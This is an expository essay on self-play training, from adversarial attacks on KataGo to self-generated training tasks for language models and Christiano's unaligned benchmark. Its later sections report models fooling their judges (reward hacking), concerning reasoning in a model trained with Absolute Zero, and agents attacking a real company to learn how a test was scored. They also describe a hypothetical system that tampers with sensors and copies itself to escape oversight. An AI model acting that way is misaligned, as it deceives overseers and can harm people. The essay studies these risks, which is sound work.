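Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, a program trained only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They had the two play each other and trained only on the adversary's moves. During its search, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. In the game, it could only place stones or pass.

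The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Once KataGo had a simple restriction on passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

The team then trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but even with ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it lost 72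 per cent of 50 games.

Yet this adversary loses to human amateurs, whom the superhuman KataGo would easily beat, so the three form a cycle like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary wins by drawing KataGo into building a large ring of stones that KataGo's network wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

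Other programs trained by self-play share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both of which are also superhuman. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and, with no computer assistance, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

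In ordinary play, the best human Go players are still far behind AI. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul with a two-stone handicap in his favour. He chose two stones, worth about 18 points, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he lost the first game and won the other two, though he said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

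In the discussion under the post *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network sees too few examples to learn how to judge them. What it learns about ordinary fights between groups does not carry over well enough to fill the gap. An opponent with the same network is unlikely to expose the problem, because it misjudges the same positions and has no reason to steer towards them. Training against a copy therefore removes the weaknesses that the copy can find, but may leave others in place for millions of games.

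### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began adding the missing examples to KataGo's public training run by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from hand-written positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used 4,096 simulations per move.

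Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, which is a stricter test than replaying a known attack.

| Defence | Attack | KataGo-style victim's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | New attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
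| Hand-written positions (December 2023 network) | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024 network) | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network design | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

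The attack that did not use rings exploited a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo's network gave up two stones where it could not legally recapture, a mistake that looking two or three moves ahead would reveal. In his comment, Wu suggested that the network had overgeneralised, because the same shape is harmless in most games and the exact form of the rule almost never matters.

The nine-round defence alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat the adversary. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. This resembles AlphaStar's league, but with only one exploiter at a time. The final KataGo reliably beat all the earlier adversaries, but it lost to new variations on the ring that a human would handle as easily as the original. Training the separate attacker took less than 5 per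 cent of the computation used for the defended program. The attacker's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent when KataGo searched more deeply, which shows that the defence did make some attacks much harder.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suspected that the convolutional design caused the weakness. The new program reached about the level of top human professionals through self-play but had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because playing against a single opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration. Their experiments don't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

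Alternating the two kinds of layer may help somewhat. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this and reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They tested networks trained on human games, using 24 recorded games of the original adversary. The result therefore concerns resistance to a known attack. KataGo had also acquired such resistance before new adversaries overcame it.

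Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation and that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. They also suggested, but did not test on Go, methods that maintain a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles, which repeatedly train a new player against a mixture of the existing ones.

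### Conventions that strangers cannot follow

When the players are partners, self-play can teach them a convention that fails with a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair trained together settles on one of the nine. Two players from separately trained pairs will probably have settled on different levers, and on average they score only about 0.11. They would score 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which they can identify without having met because its value is different. Ordinary self-play never settles on that lever, because a pair that trains together can score more with any of the others.

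Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the training objective. It needs a list $\Phi$ of the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the situation that make no difference to the rules or the score. The learner then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\;J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))$$

where $J$ is the average score, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two partners' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random for each game. With the nine equal levers constantly changing places, an agreement to pull "the third one" is worthless, and the learner chooses the tenth.

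The team tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Partners give each other hints about the colour or number of their cards and try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. With a convention, a hint can convey far more than it literally says. In one pair of separately trained agents, one used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while the other understood it as "play your second card".

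Agents trained by self-play scored 23.97 on average with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with separately trained partners. Other-play, which shuffled the five colours, barely changed the first score (23.93) but raised the second to 15.32. The best version of other-play also had agents predict which of their own cards were playable, and it scored 22.07 with separately trained partners. Training a population of agents can help against cycling, but the population can still settle on its own private convention. Hu and colleagues had also tried this approach, and it did not produce good coordination with unfamiliar partners.

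The researchers then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a strong self-play bot. With the other-play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The sample is small. The self-play bot scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in their random starting point, so its good coordination with similar programs did not carry over to people.

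Conventions of this kind also appear in much simpler settings. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* describes 30 separate training runs on a tiny version of Hanabi. The runs settled on incompatible conventions, and players that had learned different ones failed to coordinate.

Other-play removes only conventions that depend on known symmetries. Its agents could still agree, for example, that any colour hint means "play your fifth card". A later method, off-belief learning, goes further by changing how an agent interprets its partner. As *The Convention Gap* (2026) describes it, the agent reads past actions as if a fixed policy had taken them, but assumes that future play will follow the policy it is learning. At the first level of training, a hint therefore means only what it literally conveys. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*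 (2026) notes that later levels allow more interpretation, which lets some conventions back in.

Both methods help an agent avoid arbitrary conventions, but the agent still needs information about people to learn the conventions they actually use.

### Anchoring self-play to human play

Diplomacy is a seven-player board game that mixes cooperation with competition, since players form and break alliances. In its "no-press" version, players cannot talk and must infer one another's intentions from their moves. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues argue that self-play alone is not enough for games that involve cooperating with humans. They first trained a policy to imitate human players, then used self-play to look for better moves, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation.

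In its simplest form, such a penalty leads to the policy

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

where $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would choose action $a$, $u(a)$ is the expected reward, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the anchor. Suppose people choose A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, and the expected rewards are 1 and 2. With $\lambda=1$, the policy chooses A about 60 per cent of the time and B about 40. With $\lambda=0.1$ it almost always chooses B, and with a very large $\lambda$ it just copies people. If the two rewards are equal, the policy keeps the human proportions whatever the value of $\lambda$. A driver trained in this way among people who nearly all keep right would therefore keep right too, although self-play alone could have settled on either side.

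Bakhtin and colleagues entered two agents trained by anchored self-play in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both agents had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking.

This remedy needs records of human play, and AlphaGo Zero was remarkable partly because it did without them. The developer also has to choose how strongly to anchor the policy to human play, a choice that didn't arise in Go. A weak anchor lets the policy drift into conventions that people can't follow, while a strong one keeps it close to human play even where a better move is available.

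## How far has self-play carried over to language models?

The Diplomacy agents had to learn how people play before self-play could help them. A language model already has much of this knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of human writing. It still lacks an opponent of the right strength and a rule that determines who has won, both of which Go provides. Developers often use a copy of the model to set problems in place of the opponent. To judge the answers, they use a verifier, such as a program that checks them, or the model's own verdicts if they have no verifier.

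### AlphaZero with proofs instead of moves

Formal mathematics is the part of language-model work most like a board game. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, every step must follow fixed rules. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof in the same terms as AlphaZero. The position is the facts proved so far and the current goal, a move is a proof tactic (a command that carries out one step of reasoning), and the reward is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise.

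AlphaProof combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It searches over possible steps to find a proof or disproof, and trains the model on each proof or disproof that Lean verifies. Because AlphaProof has no opponent, it resembles MuZero on Atari more than AlphaGo Zero.

People have written too few formal problems for this kind of training. Google DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that 80 million formal problems were used in training. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because AlphaProof can learn from disproving a false statement.

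AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Their score is only loosely comparable to a contestant's, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

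During the contest, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem and trained on its proofs of them until it could prove the original. This part is self-play in the broad sense, because the system supplied its own tasks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* credits Lean's checking with "completely eliminating" false reasoning. That is true of the formal proof, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original question.

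### A model that writes its own exercises

AlphaProof started from problems that people had written, but *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used none in its reinforcement-learning stage. One language model acts as both a proposer, which writes small programming tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. Python runs the programs and serves as the verifier.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns the second-largest number in a list, and supplies the input [4, 9, 7]. Python runs it and gets 7. The system can now ask three kinds of question:

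- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the 7 and has to find an input. Any list whose second-largest number is 7 counts, so Python runs the program on the solver's list to check it.
- In induction, it sees a description and several pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program. The system holds back half the pairs for the check, so a program that just lists the answers it was shown will fail.

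Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes new ones that differ from them.
2. Python runs each program twice. The system discards any program that crashes, gives two different outputs or uses a package from a list of risky ones.
3. The solver attempts the remaining tasks, and Python checks its answers.
4. A reinforcement-learning update rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for useful tasks. Both rewards change the same network.

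Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

### Rewarding the proposer

A proposer that earned a reward whenever the solver failed could simply set impossible tasks. One that earned a reward whenever the solver succeeded could set trivial ones. The proposer in Absolute Zero instead earns a reward that depends on $\bar r$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

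$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a different rule. Their system has no verifier, so it takes the solver's most common answer to a question as the correct one. The reward depends on $\hat p$, the share of the solver's answers that agree with that answer:

$$r_{\text{uncertainty}}=1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

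If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, its success rate is 0.25. Absolute Zero then gives the proposer a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and R-Zero gives 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

| Successes (or matching answers) out of eight | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules keep the tasks at a useful level of difficulty, as an evenly matched opponent does in Go. As the solver improves, hard tasks become easy and earn the proposer less reward, so training pushes the proposer towards harder ones.

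Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver can barely solve. This is reasonable when Python has already computed the right answer. If the answer key is instead a guess by another system, or the solver's own best guess, and only one answer in eight matches it, the question may be badly worded or the guess may be wrong. R-Zero therefore gives little reward for such questions.

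Huang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for aiming at one half. Earlier work had shown that the distance between the current solver and the best possible one is at least proportional to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, the variance of a solver reward that is either 0 or 1, which is largest when $\hat p$ is one half. At 0.25 the variance is still three quarters of its maximum, but the reward for setting the question has dropped to half, so it falls faster than the argument requires. The argument also treats $\hat p$ as the rate of success, while R-Zero can measure only how often the solver's answers agree.

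R-Zero subtracts a repetition penalty from the proposer's reward, because the proposer could otherwise find one good question and keep rewording it. If a quarter of a batch consists of similarly worded questions, the reward for each of them drops by 0.25. Removing the penalty lowered the solver's average maths score after training from 49.07 to 45.76.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of math problems, all written by people. Their main experiments started from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a general one and one with extra training on code, each with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

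| Model | Human-written training problems | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Qwen, before training | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General Qwen with Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General Qwen trained on maths problems (ORZ) | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding Qwen, before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding Qwen with Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
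| Coding Qwen trained on coding problems (AceCoder) | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The largest improvement was in mathematics, although every training task was about code. Absolute Zero's headline claim is that its coding version beat the best earlier model, ORZ, by 1.8 points, but ORZ had started from the general version. When both started from the general version, ORZ scored 1.8 points higher. Absolute Zero clearly beat AceCoder from the same starting point, mostly because AceCoder had been trained only on code and improved little at mathematics.

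Judging by these results, Absolute Zero works about as well as training on thousands of human-written problems, at least for small models. In Go, by contrast, self-play clearly beat training on human games.

### Tests and games as verifiers

Programmers already write tests for their code, and self-play can use these tests as a verifier. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that inserts bugs into existing software and then learns to repair them. A failed repair becomes the starting point for a new, harder bug. The instructions for inserting bugs mattered, because a plain request soon produced only superficial one-line changes. The model also learned to repair bugs better when it kept receiving new ones than when it trained only on bugs from earlier rounds.

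New tasks may matter more than training the proposer to choose them. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained but let the current model keep writing tasks, the average score fell by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. Removing the earlier examples from the proposer's instructions lowered the score by 3 points, perhaps because the tasks became less varied.

*SPIRAL* (2025) aims to improve a model's general reasoning by having it play zero-sum text games against itself. An earlier system, SPAG, used a word game called Adversarial Taboo. Among language-model methods, these are the closest to self-play in Go, since the opponent is a real adversary and the rules determine the winner. The guarantee for two-player zero-sum games applies only to the game itself. A model could approach an unbeatable strategy for a simple card game without getting any better at algebra, so researchers have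 to test separately whether the skill transfers.

### Training without a verifier

R-Zero starts with two copies of a pretrained model, a challenger (the proposer) and a solver. The challenger trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed. It then writes 8,000 maths questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The system keeps a question if its most common answer appears three to seven times, and treats that answer as correct. The solver then trains on the kept questions for 15 steps, and the cycle repeats.

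The training method, called GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose six of the solver's ten answers are 12, the other four are 15, and 15 is correct. R-Zero labels the question "12", so training makes the correct answer less likely.

Huang and colleagues reported average scores on seven maths tests after three rounds. They also ran Absolute Zero from the same starting models, and a version of R-Zero with an untrained challenger.

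| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero, untrained challenger | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 42.57 | 45.01 | 46.42 | 49.93 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 48.64 | 52.10 | 52.68 | 53.72 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 26.64 | 27.51 | 27.23 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 36.41 | 36.98 | 36.60 | 38.52 |

R-Zero came first with all four models, though a maths test favours it, since it practised on maths and Absolute Zero on code. On tests of general reasoning, Absolute Zero was ahead with the smaller OctoThinker model, by 16.03 to 11.12. Training the challenger accounted for about two thirds of the gain with the smaller Qwen model but only a third with the larger one. (The paper's abstract gives the smaller Qwen's gain as 6.49 points, while its table implies 7.36.)

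The team also trained the smaller Qwen model on human-labelled problems. It averaged about 50.6 on the same seven tests, barely above the 49.9 it reached with R-Zero. Running R-Zero before training on labelled problems gave 2.35 points more than the labelled problems alone, so the two kinds of training were partly complementary.

### Why the gains stop

R-Zero's labels became less accurate as its questions became harder. Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and checked the labels against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. By this measure, 79 per cent of the labels were right in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. Accuracy also fell in a separate check with Google's Gemini, from 71.0 per cent to 48.8 over the same three rounds and to 42.2 in a fourth. The exact figures therefore depend on which model marks the labels.

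The questions did become harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of the third round's. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), which builds on R-Zero's code, reports that the solver's accuracy reward also dropped sharply during training each time a new set of questions arrived.

Eventually the solver itself got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.12 to 46.52 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. Larger models declined later, but every model Huang and colleagues tested eventually declined.

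Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline. The smallest model started to get worse after training on labels that were 70.6 per cent correct, while the largest was still improving with labels that were only 48.8 per cent correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on its own output may also lose variety and amplify its biases.

They then tried one network in both roles. Its score peaked at 47.31 in the first round, and the accuracy of its labels had fallen to 32.6 per cent by the third. They think a model that sets its own questions is too confident about the answers. Absolute Zero also uses a single network, but Python computes the reference answers, so an error shared by the two roles can't change them.

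Many later systems add a source of information beyond a single solver's votes. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes a proposer and a solver that learn to answer questions with a search engine, and both depend on what the search returns. *Agent0* adds tools to a pair of agents that start from the same model. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), the proposer also earns a reward when several variants of the solver disagree. A single solver may make the same mistake in all ten of its answers, and a variant that doesn't make it can reveal it. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge.

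*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's original reward and adds a diagnosis of what the solver needs to work on. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) criticises that reward as unreliable for teaching a model to use tools, because a question can confuse the solver even when a tool would not help answer it.

### The model as its own judge

Some methods train a model using its own earlier answers or its own scores for its answers. In 2024, Chen and colleagues introduced SPIN, which trains a model to tell human-written answers from those of its previous version and to produce answers more like the human ones. Training has nothing left to correct once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, so the human examples limit how far the model can improve. In the same year, Meta researchers introduced self-rewarding language models, which score their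 own answers and then train to prefer the ones with higher scores. This removes the limit set by human examples, but the model's scores may be wrong.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong such scores can become. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 3, 5 and 7, a player can make 19 as 7 × 3 − 2. A fixed copy of the same model scored the answers. A conventional program also checked them, but the model in training never received the program's results.

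The team tried four sets of instructions for the judge. With three of them, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Early in training the judge had rejected nearly all wrong answers, so a test at that stage would have missed the problem. With the fourth and most explicit set, the model improved by about 20 per cent, about as much as when the conventional program provided the reward.

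The fourth set worked partly because Countdown answers are much easier to check than to find. The same is true of integrals, the team's other subject, because one can check an integral by differentiating it. The Qwen model generated 9,000 practice problems, solved them and judged its own solutions. It reached 43 per cent on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a gain of 8 per cent over its starting point, and then stopped improving. Simonds and colleagues thought this was probably because the judge was fixed.

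The paper also compares the result favourably with GPT-4o's 42 per cent. The exam has only 20 questions, so a difference of one percentage point means little. The practice problems were variants of the exam's questions.

When GPT-4o served as the judge for training a stronger Qwen model, the Qwen model's score rose from 50 to 67 per cent, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42 per cent on the same exam. A judge can therefore help train a model that is better than itself at solving problems, if the solutions are easy enough to check. Simonds and colleagues left open whether judges will improve at detecting tricks as fast as models improve at finding them.

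Essays, advice and plans are much harder to check than integrals. Huang and colleagues say R-Zero would be difficult to apply to tasks such as creative writing and dialogue, because they have no clear standard of correctness. *G-Zero* (2026) proposes a form of self-play for such open-ended tasks.

### How much the model already knew

The "zero" in these names refers to the data used in reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights, while Absolute Zero and R-Zero start from models already trained on a large amount of human-written mathematics and code. Self-play may therefore be making these models more reliable at using what they learned from that text, in addition to any new abilities it gives them.

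Two results fit this explanation. Absolute Zero brought the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 46.8 on Zhao and colleagues' tests. Alibaba's instruction-trained version, which started from the same pretrained model and was trained conventionally, scored 46.7. Zhao and colleagues also cite a finding that reinforcement learning on a single human-written example can almost match training on thousands. One example can't teach much mathematics, so most of the ability in that case must have come from pretraining.

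The starting model also affects how much self-play adds. Absolute Zero improved the coding versions of Qwen2.5 by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The two larger models had almost the same average score before training, 40.2 and 40.1, so the largest probably had more ability than its starting score reflected. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and a starting score of 16.0, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from conventional reinforcement learning on human-written problems.

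The increase from 3 to 14 billion parameters is encouraging, but it is based on three models from one family. We also don't yet know how much the method would add to the largest commercial models, which have already had extensive reinforcement learning of other kinds. None of these language-model experiments has yet produced a model far better than the best humans, as self-play did in Go.

### What researchers have measured about safety

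Zhao and colleagues reported that the Llama model they had trained with Absolute Zero wrote, while reasoning about a task, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and wrote that they had seen several instances of concerning reasoning, but they printed only this one. Without a count and a comparison with Llama before the training, nobody can tell whether self-play made such text more common. A pretrained model can also produce sinister sentences because its training data includes fiction about machines.

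Effective Altruism Forum user alapmi raised a more general concern about Absolute Zero, which is that the model writes its own training tasks. Developers usually choose the tasks when they train a model on human feedback. Zhao and colleagues restricted which packages the model's programs could use, which helps protect the computer that runs them but doesn't limit the goals the model might write about in its reasoning. They acknowledged that the method still needs human oversight.

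The Countdown experiment provides firmer evidence of one danger, because Simonds and colleagues could compare the judge's marks with the true results throughout training. The model's reward kept rising after its real performance had stopped rising with it. Developers fear the same failure in systems rewarded for user satisfaction, but Countdown is simple enough for a program to detect it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harm in the wider class of agents that improve themselves through experience. They found that agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of earlier tasks, and that some introduced security flaws when they created or reused software tools. These problems appeared even in agents built on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, an agent can store memories without any change to its network, so the memory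 result is only indirect evidence about self-play training. A direct test would compare how many of the same harmful requests a model refuses before and after self-play.

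## Why is such a system the benchmark, and what would make it unsafe?

The Countdown and Absolute Zero experiments used small models and narrow tasks. In March 2018, Christiano described a far more capable system and looked for ways it would fail. The system learns by a version of AlphaZero's loop but acts in the real world instead of a game. He treated it as an unaligned benchmark, a powerful and possibly unsafe system that a safe method has to match.

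### The system Christiano described

The benchmark has three parts, which train at the same time:

- A generative model learns to predict what the system will observe after a series of actions. It does the job that the rules of the game do in AlphaZero.
- A reward function learns to predict human scores. People look at series of actions and the observations that the generative model predicts, and give each series a score. The system shows them the series that it currently rates as most promising.
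- A policy and a value function learn roughly as in AlphaZero. A tree search tries out actions inside the generative model and scores them with the reward function. The policy then learns to predict the action that the search found best, and the value function learns to predict the search's estimate.

Leaving out a small discount on later results, the search looks for the actions $a$ that maximise

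$$\mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(\cdot\mid a)}\big[\hat r(a,o)\big]$$

where $M$ is the generative model, $o$ is the series of observations it predicts, and $\hat r$ is the predicted human score. The expression contains no term for how good the outcome really is.

Like MuZero on Atari, the benchmark uses expert iteration without self-play. Its scores come from people instead of a game, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make a chatbot's answers more appealing to the people who rate them. Christiano thought it plausible that the benchmark could decisively outcompete humans with very powerful networks.

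He found it useful to have a particular algorithm in mind because he could then ask how it would cause trouble and look for a safer variant. The benchmark also sets the level of ability the variant must reach to be competitive.

Christiano kept a few such benchmarks in mind, and this one does not closely resemble the language models that came to dominate the field. David Silver and Richard Sutton point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that those models learned so much from human text that they had less need for a learned model of the world. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience and to plan with world models again. Such agents would be much closer to Christiano's benchmark.

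### Secure, competitive and scalable

Christiano had already written in *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* (2017) that he wanted a safe method to be secure, competitive and scalable.

A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary influences the system's surroundings. Christiano did not expect any system to perform well on every possible input, but he hoped that it would at least never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, as long as people kept physical control of the hardware and the training process. Testing can't establish this, because the tests may not include the input that causes the harm, so he wanted an argument for why the method works. He also expected real attacks, because attacking AI systems becomes profitable if they enforce the law or control large amounts of money, and the attacker can spend the proceeds on further attacks.

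Christiano defines competitiveness by the share of resources spent on alignment, including the extra cost of running the system. He would count a method as a success if that share fell towards zero as AI became more powerful. A developer who spends a tenth of a small project on alignment might then spend a hundredth of a much larger one. The method also shouldn't forbid any technique, since that technique might turn out to be the one that matters.

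A scalable method keeps working when the underlying learning algorithms become much stronger. Hand-written reward functions probably aren't scalable, because they only approximate what people want, and a sufficiently sophisticated learner will find where the approximation is wrong. If a method doesn't scale, researchers have to keep repairing it as AI improves. That may be impossible if AI systems do much of the research and progress becomes very fast.

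Christiano makes all three demands so strict because milder ones invite wishful thinking. People can easily decide that a method will probably be fine despite moderate overhead or a limit at some unknown level of ability, but they would find it much harder to convince themselves wrongly that it has no such overhead or limit.

### Plans that look good to the people scoring them

The search in the benchmark selects plans by how good they look to people. As long as people understand each action, they can give a low score to a plan that reaches a good-looking result by bad means. Christiano expected this check to stop working as the system improved, because people would no longer understand the reasons for many of its actions. They could then judge a plan only by its predicted observations, which give a narrow view of the world.

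Suppose the system runs a town's water supply and people score its plans by the predicted readings of the water-quality sensors. Most plans repair pipes and filters, which improves the readings slowly, and none of them scores above 9 out of 10. One plan in a million instead recalibrates the sensors, through steps that nobody recognises as tampering. The readings become perfect at once, so the plan scores 10, although the water is no cleaner.

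If the system chooses the best of 100 random plans, the chance that one of them tampers with the sensors is about 1 in 10,000. With a million plans it is about 63 per cent, and with ten million it is more than 99.99 per cent. The system chooses such a plan whenever there is one among the candidates, because it has the highest score. The scoring is equally accurate in all three cases, but a larger search is more likely to find the rare plans that people misjudge.

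Tree search would probably find the tampering sooner than random sampling, because it concentrates on plans that already score well. The policy would then learn to suggest tampering, and the next search would begin from those suggestions. More human scores would not help, because people would see perfect readings and give the plan a 10, confirming what the reward function already predicted.

Christiano argued that controlling what the sensors report will often be much easier than improving the world, because far fewer things constrain the readings. Even a system with human-level ability could do this in ways that are very hard to detect, such as cooperating with an outside attacker who corrupts the sensors or putting a copy of itself on another server to help. A system that searches for highly rated actions would therefore also be searching for covert attacks like these.

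Christiano considered two instructions that developers might give the scorers. They could ask people to reward plans that leave humans in control, but people can tell only whether they seem to be in control, because they may have false information or the system may not be carrying out their instructions faithfully. Or developers could ask people to score how good the outcome is. People would then have to judge the state of the whole world, far in the future, from what appears on a screen. Christiano thought both approaches unworkable.

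The AI-testing organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 attacked a real company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

### Reward functions that are wrong on unusual inputs

In the water example, the reward function correctly predicted what people would say, but such predictions can also be wrong. Neural networks often behave strangely on inputs unlike any in their training data, so a reward function might give a very high score to a situation that people would consider terrible. The judge in the Countdown experiment made a simple version of this mistake when it accepted wrong answers that a person could have rejected with a little arithmetic.

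Christiano linked this problem to control of the environment. To produce a very unusual series of observations, a system usually needs a lot of influence over what it observes, and therefore over its surroundings. Even if strange situations are no worse than others on average, the ones the system can reach will tend to be those in which it has gained such influence.

Developers can often correct the error by having people score the strange cases and adding those scores to the training data. Christiano thought the danger was serious only if the reward function proved very hard to fix. Developers might then add barriers to make it harder for the system to interfere with its own observations. Each new barrier would stop the easier kinds of interference, until the system could control its observations only by physically overpowering people.

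### Policies that pursue other goals

Even if the developers solved both problems and had a reward function that was right about everything, the policy and value function could still be unsafe. Training selects networks that perform well in the situations met so far. Very many networks do, and some of them will have goals that agree with the reward function in those situations but not in new ones. If training selected one of these, the search would look for good ways to achieve the wrong goal, because it uses the policy and value function to decide which plans to explore.

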